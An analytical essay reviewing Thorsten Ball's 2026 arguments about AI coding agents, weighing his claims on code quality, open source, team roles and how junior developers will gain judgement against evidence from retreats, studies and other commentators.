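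Ball's account of what good code means is partly right. In 2022 he wrote that he made code easy to read, understand and review, which all help people, but he also wanted it to be easy to test, modify and delete. In the same essay he wrote that "code has mass", because people have to keep every line secure, compatible and working even if it does nothing useful. An agent may take over that work, but it still has to be done.

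The claim that humans will not modify most code already holds at Amp, but the exceptions could still be hard to handle. In *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, Verraes (2026), a software design consultant who attended the Thoughtworks retreat, expects agents to solve the easy problems and leave people with the most complex ones, in code they have never seen. Verraes also wants to be able to go back to human programmers if AI becomes too expensive.

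The argument is weakest where it generalizes from line widths to everything else. Ball himself had given a counterexample in April, when he complained in *Joy & Curiosity #81* that agents are bad at writing confident code. They keep adding checks for things that should never happen, such as a missing value or a corrupted database. On its second pass, an agent reads those checks, infers that anything is possible in the codebase, and adds more. The third pass makes it worse. Here the quality of the code affects the agent's work directly, with no human reader involved. Verraes reports that several participants at the Thoughtworks retreat had also noticed that models imitate the patterns they find in existing code.

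Ball's remedy in April was to decide the firm facts about a new program himself before letting agents work on it. He thought this mattered less for a web application built on a popular framework, because the framework already settles many of them. His September post does not mention the problem. He may believe that the models released since April no longer have it.

Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, also offers some evidence on cost, from an experiment in which five agents, using three different models, reviewed and fixed 465 pull requests from 246 open-source projects. The cost differed by 22% to 35% between typical unhealthy and typical healthy code. The experimenters measured health with a score from CodeScene, the company that published the results. Fowler takes this as further evidence that good code matters to agents, but it is not a strong argument against a prediction about the future.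 Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI ability falls 13-fold a year, and at that rate falling prices would match a 35% saving within about two months. Agents that copy each other's bad habits are a more serious problem, since cheaper tokens would let them do it faster.

Ball's wording also puts the burden of proof on those who defend good code, although nobody has proved that good code will stop mattering. Verraes treats the question as a bet. He argues that a team that keeps its standards and turns out not to need them can easily drop them, while a team that abandons them and turns out to be wrong will have to repair everything it has built. He assumes that the careless team gains nothing lasting in the meantime, but a start-up might gain a lasting advantage by reaching its customers a year earlier. Ball has linked to a piece that spells out the opposite bet, and the passage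 he quoted describes it as a gamble: if AI improves fast enough, a team can leave the mess for a later model to clean up.

Keeping code good may also take less effort. Verraes describes a setup in which one process writes working code, ordinary analysis tools look for flaws in it, and agents decide which flaws to fix and fix them one at a time. If that works, teams could have good code without any programmer having to care about it. Verraes is unsure whether low-level quality will matter for much besides token costs, but he is betting on it anyway.

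### Open source and artificial eyeballs

Ball thinks open source in its current form no longer makes sense. He quotes the old saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which means that if enough people examine a program, someone will easily spot each bug. He believes this is still true, but that AI can now examine programs too.

In April, Ball linked to a report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found a vulnerability in the open-source operating system Linux that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Anyone could have read the code during that time, so this is good evidence for Ball's view that machines can find bugs that human readers miss. Luu also reports that two programmers who adopted a testing method like Centaur's found bugs in the HTML specification and the three biggest browsers with fairly little effort.

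When machines find bugs, maintainers may receive more reports than they can handle. In issue #81 Ball also quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who expected the flood of worthless AI-written reports to give way to a steady supply of real, serious vulnerabilities, and wondered whether projects could keep up. Keles (2026), a researcher who builds testing tools, describes the problem from the bug reporter's side in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*. He filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and personally checked as many as possible. He was proud of this, but he kept feeling that bugs that billions of people had never run into might not be very important. Ball's question about how many bugs a team will tolerate applies here too, because maintainers still have to decide which bugs to leave alone, even if machines make them easy to find.

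None of this explains why open source would stop making sense, since people also share code to avoid writing the same thing twice. Ball made a better argument in 2022, when he wrote that using other people's code was not as good as he had once thought. A library needs updates, slows down loading and usually does more than its user wants, so writing one function yourself can be the better choice. Agents make this much easier. Some participants at the Thoughtworks retreat thought programmers might share specifications and ideas instead of code, and have their own agents write each implementation. They also saw a danger that people without access to AI would lose a supply of free software they can use today.

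The retreat produced a more modest proposal for contributions to existing projects. A maintainer would turn an AI-written pull request into a plain description of what it is meant to do, then decide whether the change belongs in the project. If so, the maintainer's own AI would write it from scratch, and the contributor would get the credit.

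## Skills, jobs and junior developers

Ball thinks most programmers will end up working like a maintainer who takes a contributor's idea and has an agent write the code, but still decides what the software should do. In his September post, he predicts that the craft of writing code will disappear and that building software will be a more important craft than ever. He compares writing code to shoemaking, in that Italian shoemakers still exist but most people don't wear their shoes.

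The second craft is knowing how to solve business problems with software, how other software solved them and why, when and how to ship, and how to get feedback. Ball's emphasis was different in March 2025, when he and Quinn Slack argued in Amp's *Episode 2* (2025) that programmers still needed a high-level understanding of the architecture so that the agent could fill in the details. Architecture is not on the September list, although Ball still expects people to review how a system fits together.

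### What Ball loved about writing code

In an earlier essay, *Every Line a Chance for Greatness*, Ball explained why he enjoyed programming by comparing it with air rifle shooting, a hobby he had for years. A match has 40 shots worth up to ten points each. To reach 360 points he had to average nine, so after a single seven he needed two tens to catch up. He hated having to make up lost points for the rest of the match. Programming didn't have this problem, because he could delete ten awful lines the next day and try again. A great line might be short, clear, well formatted or efficient.

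By September 2026 he doubted that most of these qualities would matter. He argues that formatting doesn't matter to agents, and that a more efficient algorithm makes no difference in 99% of software because hardly anyone runs it. When speed does matter, he says, a model can fix it. He tells readers not to judge that 99% by the very best software and developers.

Ball had made a similar argument in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, where he wrote that AI already writes code better than the average developer. Some critics say that AI cannot do what John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, can do, but Ball answered that extreme outliers reveal little about an industry. This is a stronger argument than the one about shoes, since most of the people companies employ are not outliers. It also allows for a few well-paid specialists. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking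 company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr, pointed out in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026) that some engineers still write assembly language, the instructions closest to the hardware, to make language models run faster. Their jobs pay very well because so few people can do them.

Ball loved that he lost little when an attempt at code went badly. That is still true, and he now wants it to be true of whole features.

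### Finding out what to build

On 2 June 2026 Ball published *Building Software Is Learning*, a message he had sent to the Amp team a few weeks earlier. In it he describes several short conversations that he thinks every programmer will recognise. In one, a colleague asks a programmer for a feature and the programmer agrees to build it. Partway through, the programmer admits there are three ways to do it and the best one isn't obvious. The colleague remembers that they want to ship the next day and picks the first.

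Neither the programmer nor the colleague could have settled this at the start. The programmer discovered the three options only by working on the feature, and the colleague chose between them because of a deadline that coding skill would not have revealed. In other cases, the programmer finishes the job and the colleague says that it isn't what they meant, or that they don't like it.

Ball argues that nobody can avoid these moments when building something new. To avoid them, people would have to specify everything in advance. But that is what programming is, and they can't do it yet because they are still learning what they want. He makes exceptions for fixing bugs, porting an existing feature to another language or framework, and building to a specification.

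His remedy is to find out sooner. A programmer who might have worked alone for four weeks could instead show a colleague a written plan after 30 minutes or a prototype after an hour. They could also fake a demo video, as Slack has done many times, or write the announcement first and see whether anyone likes the idea. What they show has to suit the question they want answered. People can judge a skateboard's design from the deck alone, but testers need wheels to judge how it rides. A first version with too many faults is also a waste, because people will send three days of bug reports and no opinions on whether the feature is useful.

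This note gives the reasoning behind the September post's one-line prediction that most bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing. Even if the code in all these conversations were faultless, the colleague would still be unhappy. A better model would shorten the programmer's part of the work, but the colleague would need just as long to try the feature and form an opinion. One exception is the rewrite of Bun, which was a port, so its creator already knew what the result should do.

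The prediction is less bold than it sounds, because if models make fewer coding errors, mistaken requests will cause a larger share of the remaining bugs, even if such requests become no more common.

Ball also posted twelve assertions on X in 2026 under the title "Software After Software". In *12 Bold Assertions on How AI Is Redefining Software*, Code Mala Tang summarises one of them by asking why you would consider prototyping when you can simply describe the solution. That is hard to reconcile with the June note, which recommends prototypes precisely because people can't describe the solution yet, but the wording is from the summary and Ball may have put it differently. The note is much more consistent with another question in the same passage, where Code Mala Tang asks why a team would test one idea when it could try five at once and throw away the four that fail.

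### Roles, teams and company size

Software companies commonly have product managers decide what to build, designers decide how it looks and behaves, and engineers build it. Ball predicts that this "triad" of roles will disappear, along with Agile and Scrum, which organise the work into short planned cycles. He also thinks companies will stop valuing engineers who act as "meat proxies", passing tickets to agents and reporting back to humans.

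In "Software After Software", according to Code Mala Tang, Ball argues that planning, prioritising and handing work over made sense when code was scarce and slow to write. An hour spent deciding whether to do a job is hard to justify if an agent can finish it in half an hour. Engineers will still exist, but they will work on product decisions, trade-offs and business results. Ball expects a small team with good judgement and many agents to beat a large team that adds AI to its old processes. He advises large companies to set up a small independent group that works with real systems and real data, and to let it lead the rest of the company in changing how it works.

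He gave an example in August in Amp's *When Tokens Flow Like Electricity* (2026). A user had asked on X for a way to set the default branch, the version of the code an orb starts from. Ball wrote a prompt that resembled a text message, Anthropic's Fable added the setting, and Ball tested it himself. In a traditional company, the request might have gone through a product manager, a designer and a planning meeting before anyone started work on it.

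Designing orbs themselves was a much harder job than a single setting, as the same conversation shows. Ball had insisted that every new conversation should get a fresh machine, while others wanted to run several agents on the same one. He thinks their version would have been a different product. He said that five years ago his example of very hard programming would have been a compiler optimisation. Now he finds it harder to decide what to build, in what order and with which trade-offs.

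Ball credited Amp's "great designers and engineers" with getting the details right, so design is still a specialism at his company. Slack added that nobody on the team has the whole system in their head, and that much of the work is fitting together the parts that different people know and care about. Amp has eliminated most handoffs between roles, but it still depends on people with different skills.

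Ownership replaces the process. On 8 July, Ball (2026) published *Ownership*, an internal note he had sent to the Amp team. Slack compared the team to homeowners, who can paint the walls any colour they like but have to do the repairs themselves. This suits a small group of people who trust each other and use their own product all day. It would be riskier at a company where the person who makes a change may never hear from the customers it affects.

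Ball expects the differences between large and small companies to grow, and he thinks start-ups that copy Google's practices will look even sillier. Slack explained that if a company takes three weeks to decide what to build and another week to ship it, a faster agent hardly changes the total. Some of that time may be worth keeping, because a bad change can do more damage when a company has millions of customers.

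Ball predicts that companies that refuse to change will die quietly. He admits to selection bias, since he hears about firms that are reorganising around AI, such as Shopify, and never about the others. But a firm he never hears about could also be doing well. His example was a company whose website looked about 20 years old, and it was evidently still in business.

In *Joy & Curiosity #96*, Ball wrote that companies still need more people because AI can do the work, but each person can manage only so much of it. He was drawing on a distinction between work and the capacity to manage it made by Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber. Unlike a meat proxy, such a manager makes decisions the agent could not have made alone. That is encouraging for people with good judgement, but it leaves open how beginners will develop it.

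### What Ball has said about beginners

Issue #96 opens with a list of things that seemed permanent in a programmer's life between about 2008 and 2022 but no longer do. The list includes Stack Overflow (the website where programmers answered each other's questions), O'Reilly's programming books, two-week planning cycles and heated arguments about text editors. Ball once nearly got a tattoo of the name of his editor, Vim. He also loved test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code it checks, and used it in his books, but he stopped writing tests by hand sometime in the last two years.

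Ball wrote the list from the point of view of someone with an established career. Some of the things on it helped beginners enter the profession. They learned from the books and Stack Overflow, and open-source contributions let them show their ability before anyone had employed them. Ball himself asks when a company last hired someone because of their open-source work.

Ball has said very little directly about junior developers. In September 2024, before he worked on Amp, he wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #8* that he would probably tell a beginner to read most of a long list of programming articles over one or two years while learning to program. When a reader later asked how quickly an experienced programmer could learn to use agents well, Ball said it depended on how well they communicated, solved problems and thought about products and business. He had seen many engineers struggle and others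 "just fly from the get-go". This suggests that a beginner with those abilities could do well, but the question was about experienced programmers, and Ball didn't mention beginners in his answer.

In July 2026 Ball made fun of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for predicting the loss of entry-level jobs. Amodei had suggested that AI could wipe out around half of white-collar entry-level jobs in the coming years, as ITPro reported in *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke thinks there's still a place for junior developers*. Ball objected to what he saw as Anthropic's attitude to people. He didn't dispute the forecast or offer his own.

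In the same issue, Ball comes closest to discussing how beginners learn. The novice video editor who would not have known what to ask an agent for was his nine-year-old daughter. When he told her that iMovie could cut out part of a video, she asked what "cut out" meant. They cut up the video, rearranged the parts and worked out with ChatGPT how to limit the soundtrack to certain scenes. Ball wrote that this made him think about software engineering and that he hoped it would do the same for his readers, but he did not state a conclusion. He may have meant that people learn what to ask for by doing some of the work themselves.

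Ball was studying philosophy when someone offered him a paid internship as a programmer, and he then spent more than a decade writing and reviewing code. Because he has built systems, he can now tell an agent which parts of a system matter. A beginner who starts with agents won't have that experience, and Ball has not explained what would replace it.

### How beginners might acquire judgement

In issue #72, Ball quoted one of the few experiments on this question, which was run by Anthropic. Software developers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without help from AI. Those who had help scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used a few minutes earlier, a result that goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. They finished the task slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

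Ball wasn't sure the result meant much. Ten years ago, he wrote, a study could have shown that programmers don't know exactly how the libraries they use work. He is right that programmers have always relied on code they don't understand, but these developers were supposed to be learning how to use the library, and the quiz tested what they had learned. His comparison holds only if they will never need that knowledge because an agent will always supply it. Still, a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what someone will know after a year of working with agents.

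Anthropic also found that the way people used AI affected how much they remembered. Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, has seen something similar at work. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he describes juniors who once needed three hours to find the right interface for a job. They now spend 20 minutes comparing options that an AI has found, and use the time saved to learn. This is one programmer's observation, and the benefit depends on an employer who doesn't fill that time with more tickets.

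In May 2026 an interviewer suggested to Pennarun that people who let AI answer too quickly early in their careers may skip the deeper learning they will need ten years later, when they manage projects or teams. Pennarun didn't believe it, and compared it to the fear that calculators would ruin people's minds. As a child he had learned assembly language because he could afford the $100 assembler but not the compiler, which cost another $100. He has written almost none since. He thinks knowing it still gives him an advantage, but people who never learned it can write programs that he can't, because they learned something else.

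He is more worried about people who approve an agent's requests all day without thinking. He is also worried about programmers who love the meditative side of typing code, since fewer jobs will offer it. For everyone else, he sees a much faster way to gain experience. Engineers at Tailscale who don't know how to build something now have an agent build it ten different ways and compare the results, which he called getting "10 years of experience in 1 week".

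This answer is unusually concrete, but it overestimates how quickly beginners would gain experience. Pennarun had just explained that experience used to come from building a product for two or three years, sending it to customers and learning what was wrong with it. Comparing ten versions in a week leaves out the customers, whose reactions Ball's June note tells programmers to seek. Beginners also need some judgement already to see which version is best. The method would work better if they shipped small things to real users and had an experienced colleague to explain the reactions. Ball's note describes a workplace where that could happen, though he wrote it for a team that already knew how to build software.

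Industry leaders disagree about how serious the problem is. Participants at a February 2026 retreat concluded that juniors were more profitable than ever, according to a summary quoted by Willison (2026), because AI gets them through the early months when they cost more than they produce, and they have no old habits to unlearn. The participants were more concerned about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. In *What about juniors?*, Brooker (2026) agrees that being a beginner is an advantage when everything is changing, because senior engineers find it hard to admit what they have got wrong.

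By June the mood had changed. Thoughtworks reports that several sessions at its retreat in Switzerland independently raised the fear of an "apprenticeship crisis", in which senior engineers pair only with agents and juniors lose the practical work that used to develop their taste and judgement. Both retreats could be right, because a junior with an agent may earn their salary within months and still not know five years later why one design is better than another.

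The cost of teaching juniors is another obstacle. One proposal is "preceptorship at scale", in which senior engineers sit with juniors and help them guide agents. *Junior Engineers Tragedy of the Commons* objects that a company has little reason to pay for this when it can wait for a competitor to train people and then hire them away. If every company did this, none would train the senior engineers they all need. The objection is weaker if juniors' work already covers their cost, as participants in the February retreat believed, because the company then recovers what it spent on training before a competitor can hire them.

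Many companies seem to disagree. *AI Is Eating the Apprenticeship* cites a 2025 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 54% of engineering leaders planned to hire fewer juniors because AI lets senior staff do more. The survey doesn't show how many juniors their companies went on to hire. But Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior engineers with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard".

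In July Ball quoted a passage from an essay by the AI company Thinking Machines about Toyota, long a leader in automation. In 2014 Toyota put expert craftsmen back on its production line so that knowledge of the craft would grow. The man in charge explained that mastering a machine requires the skill to teach it. Ball wrote that he "really, really, really, really" liked this part. Applied to software, it would mean that companies should pay some people to keep writing code, so that somebody knows enough to direct the agents. Ball has not drawn that conclusion, and his own team hardly writes any code by hand.
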